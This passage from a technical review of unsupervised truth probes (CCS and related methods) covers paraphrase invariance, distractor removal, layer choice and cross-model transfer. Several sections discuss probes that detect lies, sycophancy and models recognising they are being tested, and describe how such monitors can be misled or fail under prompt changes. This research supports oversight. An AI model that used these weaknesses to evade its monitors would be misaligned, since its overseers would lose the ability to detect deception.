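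The method has a closed-form solution because every term is quadratic in θ, so the weighted sum can be written as θᵀAθ for a single symmetric matrix A. At the maximum, Aθ = λθ, so θ is an eigenvector of A and the sum equals its eigenvalue λ. The best direction is the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue, which need not be the largest in absolute value. In the example, the eigenvalue −18 is larger in absolute value than 5 but belongs to the worst direction. The result does not depend on a random starting point, which is also true of the eigenproblem probes that Schouten and Bloem developed later. The sign of θ is still ambiguous, and the EleutherAI team used labelled examples to choose it.

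The invariance term is useless on its own, because a direction along which nothing varies gives every paraphrase the same score. It might also add little to the other terms. In the example, if its weight were zero, the second coordinate would still score 5 and the first 0, because averaging over the paraphrases cancels the first coordinate before the variance is calculated.

The team tested VINC-S on the benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which has 12 datasets and a set of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, where the models answer truthfully, and tested them on harder questions with "Bob". Before training, they erased linear information about which paraphrase each activation came from, which has a similar purpose to subtracting each template's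 mean.

The best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers when the paraphrases shared a standard format, compared with 0.63 for the supervision term alone and 0.611 for top-component clustering. The best settings were all those that included the variance term and left out negation consistency, which lowered this average. Some of them used the paraphrase penalty and others didn't, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the gain. The 0.648 is also somewhat inflated, because the settings were chosen by their results on the test itself. At the earliest layer where the probes came close to their best performance, the choice of weights hardly mattered as long as the variance term was included.

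The team judged that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". They noted that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, had also found paraphrase invariance unhelpful. They still thought it was worth trying again with more capable models, which may represent paraphrases more consistently.

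Their test measured whether a probe trained in truthful contexts still works in untruthful ones, not whether it ignores wording. They also averaged each probe's scores over the paraphrases before calculating AUROC, so the results cannot show whether the individual scores became more alike. The results also don't show how much accuracy varies across templates the probe has not seen.

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a more direct measurement from another field, but its results are no more encouraging. It added a consistency penalty to a classifier that identifies what a user wants. The share of consistent predictions went from 89.4% to 89.0% on one dataset, which is within noise, and fell from 66.5% to 58.8% on another. The paper proposes that the classifier's ordinary training already pulled examples of the same class together, so the penalty had little effect. The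 paraphrases were also crude, since they were made by swapping, deleting and repeating words, and deleting a word can change what a sentence means.

### Removing a prominent distraction

A probe can also vary with wording because it has learned something other than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by changing how the activations are normalised. The work builds on an experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues ended half of their prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Unsupervised probes often learned to detect the word instead of the sentiment of a film review.

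Both halves of a contrast pair end with the same word, so its effect should cancel when one half is subtracted from the other. Laurito and colleagues propose that it doesn't because models also represent combinations of features. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise. The "positive" half minus the "negative" half is then +2 for every Banana pair and −2 for every Shed pair. Across the whole dataset, the mean of the "positive" texts is zero, so ordinary normalisation leaves this pattern in place. Among the Banana texts alone, the "positive" mean is +1 and the "negative" mean is −1, so subtracting each mean from its own texts removes the pattern.

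Cluster-Norm looks for such groups without knowing what distinguishes them. It averages the two activation vectors in each pair, which should cancel both the answer word and the truth of the statement, and then clusters the averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of groups. Within each group, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, separately for each answer word. CCS or top-component clustering then runs as usual. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that if the pair averages did contain information about truth, the method could remove some of the information the probe is meant to find.

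The tests of Cluster-Norm used Mistral-7B and held out 30% of the examples. The first two tests below used film reviews, one with a random word added at the end and the other with the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice. The other three applied the default, literal and professor templates to CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims. Each cell gives the accuracy with ordinary normalisation, then with Cluster-Norm.

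| Test | CCS (%) | Top-component clustering (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |
| Default template | 66 → 65 | 66 → 66 | 81 |
| Literal template | 73 → 74 | 79 → 79 | 81 |
| Professor template | 76 → 76 | 79 → 79 | 81 |

Cluster-Norm greatly reduced the effect of the random word across six models, but it did not reduce the differences between templates. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the longer templates change the quality of the knowledge feature. But supervised probes reached about the same accuracy on every template, which is evidence against this and suggests that the longer templates only made existing information more prominent.

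The gains may also be limited to simple distractions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, along with a remark that a professor had reached one of the answers. Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve CCS or top-component clustering. A possible reason is that the professor's answer was a different number in each problem, so the prompts may not have formed neat groups as they did with two repeated words. Canavan and colleagues also combined the scores of many probes, which helped with some distractions but not reliably.

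### What invariance training cannot remove

Training a probe to ignore wording can only remove variation that the training texts contain. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on the same statements after an instruction to judge whether they were correct. The directions of the two sets of probes mostly had low cosine similarity, and the probes trained without an instruction did not transfer consistently to prompts with one. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. Training on many rewordings of the instruction would therefore miss the larger source of variation, which is whether the prompt contains an instruction at all.

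The same applies to kinds of lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any one of five types of truth generalised to the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on statements that followed a request to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all of these domains did well on each, but that result doesn't show whether it would work on a new one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends training supervised probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception exist.

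Another option is to train the language model, rather than the probe, to be robust to changes in the prompt. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) does this without labels. The model's answers may become more stable, but they can still be consistently wrong, and the training changes the model whose knowledge the probe was meant to reveal.

A probe can also be perfectly invariant to wording and still track the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS loss by taking any yes-or-no property h of a question and constructing a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. If h is the same for every paraphrase of a question, the probe scores them all the same, so an invariance penalty would add nothing to its loss.

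Alice's opinion is a property of this kind. Rewording the review or the question doesn't change her opinion, so the penalty doesn't discourage a probe from tracking it. A researcher who suspected that a probe was doing this could show the model each review twice, once with Alice approving and once with her disapproving, and treat the two versions as paraphrases. The penalty would then push the probe away from her opinion, but only because the researcher already knew which feature to vary.

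## Does it matter which layer and which token the probe reads?

The choice of layer and token matters mostly when the test text differs from the probe's training data. When the two are similar, probes on many of the middle and later layers have almost the same accuracy. Accuracy varies more when extra words follow the answer or when the task changes, and probes on the last layer of a text-predicting model then tend to do worse than probes on the middle layers.

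### Why depth and position could matter

GPT-J and most current models predict text from left to right. In such a model, the last layer's vector is used only to score every possible next token. Later tokens can draw on the vectors of all the earlier layers but not the last, so the last layer needs to hold only what helps to predict the next token. After "Are cats mammals? Yes", that token may well be a line break whether or not the answer is right. Middle layers feed into many later computations, so they may hold more general information about the text.

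There is less reason to expect general information to fade towards the end of the encoder in T5 and UnifiedQA, because the decoder relies on the encoder's last layer to write an answer.

The choice of token also matters, because a token's activations reflect that token as well as the text before it. A probe that reads the full stop after an answer works only if the model has carried the relevant information to that position.

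### Layers in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues used the last layer for their main results, but they also trained CCS on every second layer of all six models. On T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS was more accurate on middle layers than on those at the end. They took this as evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's output, since the layers closest to the output should otherwise do best.

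Burns and colleagues' test with a prefix of absurd answers also suggests this, because on UnifiedQA the prefix lowered CCS accuracy only when the probe read decoder activations. However, the two conditions differed in input as well as depth. To get encoder activations, they gave the encoder both the question and the proposed answer, and gave the decoder an empty text. To get decoder activations, they gave the encoder the question and the decoder only the answer. Splitting the text between encoder and decoder could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

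"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" probes the encoder of T5 and UnifiedQA but the decoder of T0, because those generally had the lower CCS loss. This is a reasonable way to choose without labels, but features unrelated to truth can satisfy the loss equally well, so a low loss does not show that a layer is a good layer to probe for truth.

The choice of layer mattered less on Chinchilla-70B, where it did not affect the results much. The experiments described earlier used layer 30 of 80, which was often a good choice. When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, the unsupervised probes predicted that opinion at every layer tested, so reading a different layer did not help them find the intended feature.

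### What happens when words follow the answer

In the main CCS experiments, the text always ended with the answer. Roger reasoned in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that if CCS detects whether a text is true, it should still work when a few words follow the answer. He added a full stop, "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" to the end of each text. He tested GPT-J and UnifiedQA, using only datasets on which a supervised probe of the last layer was at least 90% accurate.

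On UnifiedQA, the suffixes made no difference at the encoder's last layer or eight layers earlier. On GPT-J's last layer, a full stop did no harm, but the two longer suffixes made CCS much less accurate on some datasets. Eight layers earlier, they did much less harm. Without a suffix, CCS was about equally accurate at the two GPT-J layers, so a test in the usual format would have given no reason to prefer the earlier one.

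Roger also found that UnifiedQA's accuracy was highest at the encoder's last layer, which seems to contradict Burns and colleagues' finding that middle layers have an advantage. The results are compatible if "middle" refers to the whole network, because the encoder ends roughly halfway through it.

His speculative explanation is that both models build up abstract information over their layers but use it in different places. UnifiedQA's encoder passes the information to the decoder, so it should be most available at the encoder's last layer. GPT-J uses it to predict the next token and may discard whatever does not help. After "Mark for this question:", the next token is probably a number or a grade, so the last layer may hold mainly information relevant to predicting that token.

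The suffixes did not affect supervised probes, even at GPT-J's last layer, which fits this account poorly. Information about truth was still there in a form that a linear probe could read, and Roger said he could not explain this. One possible explanation is that the suffixes make this information less prominent without removing it. Labels can guide a probe to a direction along which the activations vary only a little, whereas the CCS confidence loss favours directions along which they vary a lot. If that is the reason, GPT-J's last layer is a poor place for an unsupervised probe in particular. The evidence covers only one text-predicting model and two of its layers, which is too little to establish "eight layers from the end" as a general rule.

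### The answer token and the full stop

Reading the full stop did little harm to CCS on GPT-J, but it can greatly reduce the accuracy of a simpler method. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, reading either the answer token or the full stop after it. The table gives accuracies for five of their nine datasets. The CCS figures are medians over 30 seeds.

| Dataset | CCS, answer (%) | CCS, full stop (%) | Top-component clustering, answer (%) | Top-component clustering, full stop (%) |
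|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 92 | 100 | 56 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 99 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 93 | 94 | 53 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI (inference) | 86 | 85 | 77 | 81 |

On "cities", which contains statements about the country a city is in, the accuracy of top-component clustering fell from 99% to 51%, while CCS lost one point. Top-component clustering failed because the direction with the highest variance at the full stop represented something other than truth. The direction with the second-highest variance still classified 97% of the "cities" statements correctly. The second direction also worked for Amazon reviews, at 92%, and the fourth did for comparisons, at 94%.

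A small example shows how CCS can avoid this mistake. Suppose that along one direction, each member of a contrast pair is equally likely to lie at +3 or −3, independently of the other. The difference between the members has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18. Along the truth direction, one member always lies at +2 and the other at −2, so the difference is +4 or −4 and its variance is 16. Top-component clustering picks the direction with a variance of 18, even though half of the pairs have both members on the same side. The CCS consistency loss penalises those pairs and favours the truth direction.

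This qualifies the earlier finding that top-component clustering reached about 97% of CCS's accuracy. That figure came from texts that ended with the answer, where the contrast between the two halves is usually the most prominent difference. Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem methods, which reward consistency relative to variance, reached at least 93% at the full-stop token on all three datasets where top-component clustering failed.

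The better token to read depends on the dataset. On SNLI, reading the full stop instead of the answer token raised mean CCS accuracy from 71% to 85% and reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 14 points to 6. On COPA, it lowered mean accuracy from 59% to 48%.

Burns and colleagues moved the answer even further from the token the probe reads, by putting the word "positive" or "negative" before an Amazon review and having CCS read the review's last token. On a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, CCS was 93.7% accurate, about the same as with their usual prompts and fine-tuned model. Answers taken from the model's output at the same position were only 71.6% accurate. The result may not carry over to harder questions or to models that predict the next token, because sentiment is an easy feature to find and every token's activations in DeBERTa can depend on the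 whole text.

### Layer and token choice when the task changes

Probes reading two different layers can perform similarly on familiar data but very differently on a new task. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) showed this with supervised probes that predict whether a model's own answers are reliable. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and were scored with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the probe ranks answers by correctness as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. The scores below are averages over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

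| Activations read | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the response | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over the response | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last response token | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, random response token | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The middle layer's advantage over the last layer grew from 0.06 to 0.30 when the task changed. Similarly, averaging over the response's tokens was barely better than reading the last token on the same dataset, but much better after the task changed, when a randomly chosen token also beat the last one.

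Reading from middle layers reduced the problem, but even in the best case the probe's score fell by more than half on a different task. With short answers, the probability that the model had assigned to its own answer outperformed the middle-layer probe in every test that involved a shift in the data.

Supervised truth probes also seem to work best on layers before the last. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through seven Qwen2.5 models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers, including layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which is only about 41% of the way through. Accuracy then fell more sharply in the late layers of base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in chat models. This would fit Roger's explanation if chat training makes information about truth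 more useful near the model's output, but the study did not test that.

### Why the best layer is hard to identify

The best layer is often barely better than its neighbours. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared ten layers in each of three models, using probes for truthfulness, for sentiment and on PopQA, a question-answering dataset. The best layer beat the layer used in the main experiments by at most 0.006 AUROC, and the 95% intervals for the two layers overlapped in all nine combinations of model and probe.

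When several layers are this close, chance determines which one scores highest. The example below uses a model with 32 layers and two test sets of 400 questions each. Its numbers are invented, but the random errors are of a realistic size.

| Layer | True accuracy (%) | Test set A (%) | Test set B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| 12 | 84.8 | **86.5** | 84.0 |
| 16 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
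| 20 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| 24 | 84.8 | 84.0 | **86.0** |
| 32 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

Layer 16 has the highest true accuracy, 85.2%, but layer 12 scores highest on test set A and layer 24 on test set B. The apparent best layer moves by 12 layers, or 38% of the model's depth, while the highest score changes by only half a point. The highest scores on both test sets exceed 85.2% because picking the highest score tends to select a layer whose random error is positive.

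A larger test set would help only slowly. Suppose the probes at two layers differ in accuracy by 0.2 points, and that on 10% of questions only one of them is right. The standard error of the measured difference is about √(0.10/n), where n is the number of questions. With 400 questions, that is 1.6 points, so the worse layer would score higher about 45% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points, half the true difference, would take about 100,000 questions.

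Real probes show the same instability. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises a test. It re-examined a published claim that the best layer's relative depth changes with model size. When the test items were resampled, the best layer shifted across a median of 26% of the model's layers (about seven layers in a 28-layer model) and up to 83%. The best layer's position is therefore too imprecise to show that its relative depth changes with model size, though it may.

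The same caution applies when papers report different best layers for different datasets. For example, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) chose the layer for its truth probes separately for each combination of model and dataset. This avoids assuming that one layer suits them all, but if probes perform about equally well across layers, differences between the chosen layers may mean very little.

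An unstable best layer doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed for information about the characters in words, compared the accuracy of the best layer on the test data with that of a layer chosen using separate data. The gap averaged between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. Choosing a layer is riskier when the intended use differs from the test, since Stacey and colleagues found that layers with similar scores on familiar data could have very different scores on a new task.

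Noël originally recommended excluding the first and last layers, but withdrew the advice after testing it on new prompts. The estimated effect of the exclusion on a coefficient for how reliably scores distinguish models ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, so it could have helped or harmed. Noël now recommends reporting how often each layer ranks first when the items are resampled.

Another option is to read every layer and token. Wu and Wei compared a linear probe of the last token at one layer with a probe that scores every token using all the layers. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the larger probe has 100,352 weights and the single-layer one has 3,584. The larger probe did better with many labels, but the single-layer probe needed fewer to come close to its own best performance. Reading every layer and token therefore avoids the choice but requires more labelled data, which CCS was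 designed to do without.

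## Do results on one model hold for another?

CCS beat zero-shot answering on four of the five models in its headline average, but the size of its advantage varied widely. A result can also hold for another model in three senses. The method might work again when a researcher trains a new probe on the new model. A probe trained on one model might work on another without retraining. Or probe scores might show which of two models has more latent knowledge. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, since a method could succeed on every model even if no single probe worked on two of them.

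### The CCS gain, model by model

The table breaks down the average advantage of CCS over calibrated zero-shot answering, 4.0 percentage points in the original experiments.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Gain (points) | Supervised ceiling (%) | Ceiling minus CCS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 | 86.1 | 7.6 |
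| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 | 84.6 | 13.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 | 89.8 | 7.7 |
| T0 (left out of the average) | 90.5 | 77.6 | −12.9 | 90.5 | 12.9 |

T5 accounts for more than half of the total gain, and without it the average gain falls to 1.9 points. T5's own answers were also easy for CCS to beat, because they were only 58.8% accurate while a supervised probe could reach 84.6%.

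Burns and colleagues calculated that sampling error in their averages was at most 0.8 points and concluded that the gain was highly significant. That calculation applies to new questions put to the same models. Predicting the gain on a new model is much harder, because there are only five models to go on. If these five were a random sample of possible models, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about −3 to +11 points. They weren't, so this interval is only a rough guide.

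The abstract reports a 4-point average gain over zero-shot accuracy "across 6 models", but that average leaves out T0. Excluding T0 was reasonable because it had trained on most of the datasets, and even on some of the test questions, so its zero-shot accuracy is not a fair baseline. Including it would reduce the average gain to 1.2 points. The 4-point claim therefore covers only models that haven't trained on most of the test tasks. Developers often include public datasets in a model's training, so many current models may resemble T0 more than T5 in this respect.

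CCS itself did poorly on T0, which the unfair baseline doesn't explain. A supervised probe reached 90.5% on the same activations, so they contained information that CCS missed. Using T0's decoder activations instead of its encoder activations probably wasn't the main problem, because CCS on UnifiedQA was almost as accurate with decoder activations (81.0%) as with encoder activations (82.1%). More varied training data helped. When Burns and colleagues trained one CCS probe on all ten datasets, its accuracy on T0 rose to 84.8%, which closed more than half of the gap to the supervised probe.

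The choice of unsupervised method also mattered most on T0. Top-component clustering scored 65.3%, while a variant called bimodal salience search scored 79.0%. The variant looks for a direction along which the activation differences form two tight groups, regardless of the variance along that direction. On each of the other five models, the two methods differed by at most 2.1 points. A plausible explanation is that T0's highest-variance direction often represents something other than truth.

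### Is the information missing, or does CCS miss it?

The supervised ceiling helps separate two reasons for a low CCS score. If the ceiling is also low, a linear probe may have little information to find at that layer. If the ceiling is much higher than the CCS score, the information is there but CCS did not find it.

CCS was 20.4 points less accurate on GPT-J than on UnifiedQA. Of that difference, 11.7 points came from the supervised probe's lower accuracy on GPT-J, and 8.7 points came from a wider gap between CCS and the supervised probe. On GPT-J and RoBERTa, CCS exceeded 50% accuracy by only about two fifths as much as the supervised probe did, compared with about four fifths on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA.

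On RoBERTa, top-component clustering, which is also unsupervised, scored 65.7%. This was 3.6 points better than CCS and slightly better than calibrated zero-shot answering. The poor CCS result on RoBERTa is therefore due to both the method and the model.

The ceiling only estimates the available information. It can be too low because a supervised probe with thousands of weights learns imperfectly from a few hundred labelled questions. It can also be too high as a measure of the model's knowledge, because a probe trained on labels can learn to combine features that the model never combines into a judgement about truth.

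### Why models might differ

A model's general design does not determine how accurate CCS is on it. Of the six models, CCS had the lowest accuracy on GPT-J, the only one built purely to predict the next token, but its accuracy was almost as low on RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions. CCS was 16.4 points more accurate on DeBERTa than on RoBERTa, even though the two have the same general design and Burns and colleagues fine-tuned both on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

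In the 2023 workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated the poor results on text-predicting models and improved them by building on earlier work at EleutherAI. The original GPT-J score is therefore not a limit for this kind of model. They also added "early exit" baselines, which compute the model's answer from an earlier layer as though it were the last. CCS might beat the final answer on some models only because it reads a better layer, and these baselines help test that. The layer probably doesn't explain GPT-J's low score, however, because with the usual prompts CCS was about equally accurate at the two GPT-J layers that were compared.

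Results on Chinchilla-70B are further evidence that unsupervised probes can work on text-predicting models. Farquhar and colleagues found that, with their default prompt, the probes were highly accurate on film reviews but not on BoolQ, which is harder.

Training a model to answer questions has a clearer effect. UnifiedQA is T5 with this extra training, so the two models have the same design. Compared with T5, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy was 21.6 points higher, its CCS accuracy 10.6 points and its supervised ceiling only 5.2 points. The training mostly improved how well the model used information that a linear probe could already read in T5. It also seems to have made that information easier for CCS to find. Because zero-shot accuracy rose more than CCS accuracy, the advantage of CCS over zero-shot shrank from 12.7 points to 1.7.

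Farquhar and colleagues tested three models, including T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, which allow a similar comparison for instruction tuning, the extra training that distinguishes T5-FLAN-XXL from T5-11B. They added random words and an explicit opinion to the prompt, and also tried a less obvious distraction in a topic-classification task. Half of the texts were about companies, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice, described as an anti-capitalist, giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company.

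| Model | Random word at the end | Alice states her opinion | Alice avoids saying "company" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-70B | Probes of film reviews often detect the word | One mention is enough to mislead probes | Almost half of CCS seeds follow Alice on company texts |
| T5-11B | Similar on reviews and BoolQ, with lower accuracy | One mention is enough | CCS is about 60% accurate on other topics, with or without Alice's errors |
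| T5-FLAN-XXL | More resistant, though some CCS seeds learn the word | Several mentions are needed | Accuracy stays high |

Chinchilla-70B was easier to distract than T5-FLAN-XXL despite having more than six times as many parameters, so size alone did not protect against distraction. Instruction tuning seems to have helped T5-FLAN-XXL, but its probes still predicted Alice's opinion when she repeated it often enough. The tuning data may also have included tasks like those in the test. If so, training on those tasks would explain some of the resistance.

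Whether results hold across models may depend on which feature is most prominent in each model's activations. On T5-11B, CCS was much more accurate on company texts than on other topics, even when Alice made no errors. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the probe had mostly learned whether a text was about a company. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the most prominent direction did separate right from wrong answers, but the second most prominent separated company texts from the rest. Farquhar and colleagues described the success as partly luck, because the order could easily have been reversed. A test on one model therefore does not establish which feature will be most prominent in another.

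### Evidence from newer models

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with CCS, ranging from 110 million to 9 billion parameters, and seven of the models are versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma. The probes separated harmful statements from safe ones rather than false from true.

CCS was at least 75% accurate in 28% of the layers of models with two billion parameters or more, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. Size may not be the cause, because the larger models were all Llama and Gemma models, while the smaller ones included older designs such as GPT-2 and DeBERTa. Comparing the 2-billion and 9-billion parameter Gemma models would test the effect of size better, but only at two sizes.

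The study found that median CCS accuracy differed by only 0.9 points between encoders and decoders, and that encoder results varied less between layers. Sadiekh and colleagues suggest that encoders have more stable representations because each token can draw on text in both directions. But the layer counts show that this comparison covered only the smaller models, where CCS seldom worked. The medians could be similar because the probe found little in either group of layers, and low variation near chance accuracy doesn't show that the probe tracks truth stably.

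Instruction-tuned and safety-tuned models generally had higher accuracy and more consistent scores than base models, which fits the results for UnifiedQA and T5-FLAN-XXL. But safety tuning teaches a model to treat harmful and safe text differently, so it could make that distinction more prominent without making truth easier to find.

### Can a trained probe move to another model?

A probe's weights refer to particular coordinates, and there is no reason to expect two models to use the same ones. Suppose model A represents a true statement as (1, 0) and a false one as (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) scores them +1 and −1. Model B has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so the true statement is at (0, 1) and the false one at (−1, 0). The probe from model A scores both of these −1.

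Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each text through its angles to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. The angle between activation vectors u and v is

angle(u, v) = arccos[u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)]

In the example, suppose two anchors lie at (2, 0) and (0, 2) in model A, and therefore at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) in model B. The true statement's angles to the anchors are 0° and 90° in both models, and the false statement's are 90° and 0°. A probe that takes these angles as input works on either model. Real models don't differ by a simple rotation, so the method works only to the extent that they arrange texts similarly.

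The main version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so it doesn't need to match layers between models. It uses 300 anchors for most tasks. Moving a probe to a new model requires running the anchors through that model but doesn't require labels from it.

Bakker and Louizos tested six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on trivia and safety, and a separate group of four models on mathematics. The last column below gives the AUROC when they chose a probe by how well it worked on other models and applied it unchanged to a new one. They used labels to train the original probes, so their results do not show whether a CCS probe would transfer.

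| What the probe predicts | Same model, ordinary probe | Same model, anchored probe | New model, anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, SciQ (science) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

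Ordinary probes did not transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the models have the same number of layers and the same vector length, which allows a probe to be moved directly from one to the other. Their average AUROC on trivia was 0.480, compared with 0.940 for anchored probes. One transfer on SciQ scored 0.196, far below chance. CCS evaluations usually allow the probe's sign to be reversed, which would have changed that score to 0.804 and hidden the failure. A test of whether a CCS probe transfers should therefore fix the sign on the original model.

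Anchored probes also failed to transfer in some cases. On TruthfulQA, probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model did well. Llama-3.2-3B also answered the questions least accurately, at 55.8%. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, transfer scores rose with the accuracy of the model's own answers, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

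Bakker and Louizos take this as a sign that transfer is less reliable for weak models. Another possible explanation, which matters more for latent knowledge, is that the transferred "correct option" probes mostly detected which option the model was about to choose. Such probes would do well on accurate models and fail on inaccurate ones, as these did. The probes read the model just before it answers, when its activations also encode its choice, and probes for that choice transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Scoring the transferred "correct option" probes only on questions that the new model answers wrongly would help to tell the explanations apart.

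An experiment with three sizes of Llama 3 shows the same pattern. The probes predicted the correct option on MMLU.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the smallest model scored much higher on the largest model than on the smallest. This is promising for developing probes with less compute by using a small model. It also shows that the score depends more on the model being tested than on the model used to train the probe.

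A probe that transfers to a new model on one task may not transfer on another. Probes from the original group of models predicted the correct trivia option on GPT-OSS-20B with an average AUROC of 0.944. When predicting whether maths solutions were correct, transferred probes scored only 0.524 on the same model, although a probe trained on it reached 0.785. The information was therefore linearly readable, but the transferred probes did not detect it. This might be partly because GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its weights, but it also differs from the other models in other ways.

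### Changing the prompt as well as the model

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether probes trained on the usual prompt still worked on a shorter one, without retraining them. This "minimal" prompt contained the question and options but left out the instruction to answer with only a letter. The figures below are for predicting the correct option, averaged over two-choice and four-choice versions of the three trivia datasets.

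| Probe | AUROC, usual prompt | Change with minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same model | 0.934 | −0.111 |
| Anchored, same model | 0.937 | −0.081 |
| Anchored, new model | 0.896 | About 0.011 in size |

With the minimal prompt, the transferred probes did better than ordinary probes, which were trained on the model itself. The ordinary probes' average fell to about 0.82, while the transferred probes' average stayed close to 0.9. The difference was even larger in the share of positive cases detected at a 10% false-positive rate, which fell by 23.7 points for ordinary probes but changed by 1.4 points for transferred ones.

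Probes that predicted which option the model would choose did not show the large drop, and mostly changed by no more than a few points. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that same-model probes rely partly on features specific to one model and one prompt, which transferred probes cannot use. The pattern also fits the idea that transferred probes mostly detect the model's choice, since that signal persisted through both a change of model and a change of prompt. If so, transferred probes are stable because they track what the model is about to say, whereas a latent knowledge probe is supposed to detect more than that.

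### Can probe scores rank models?

In the original CCS results, UnifiedQA, DeBERTa, T5, RoBERTa and GPT-J rank in that order under CCS, top-component clustering, bimodal salience search and supervised probes, which serve as the ceiling. The rank of the sixth model, T0, depends on the method: first with supervised probes, second with bimodal salience search, third with CCS and fifth with top-component clustering.

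Even if the order of models is stable, it is hard to interpret as a ranking of knowledge. UnifiedQA scores 10.6 points higher than T5 on CCS, but its ceiling is only 5.2 points higher, so about half of the CCS difference may reflect how easy the information is to find. RoBERTa and GPT-J differ by just 0.4 points on CCS, which is too little to rank them. A single anchored probe ranks the three Llama models by size, as expected, but if its score mostly follows the accuracy of their answers, an ordinary test would give the same ranking.

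The CCS ranking also averages over templates, and an order that holds on average need not hold for each one.

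## How much of a probe's score belongs to the model and how much to the prompt?

In the only study that seems to have measured this directly, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in a probe's score. Much of the rest came from how each model responded to each prompt. These probes detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. No published study appears to split the scores of truth probes in the same way, although the method, generalizability theory, works for any score that depends on the experimenter's choices.

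### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory grew out of educational testing. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, give the example of a clinical exam in which a student's mark depends partly on the examiner, the person playing the patient and the medical case. For probes, the model corresponds to the student, and the template and test items are facets, like the examiner and the case.

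A fully crossed design scores every model with every template on every block of test items, where a block is simply a group of questions. The analysis then treats each score as a sum:

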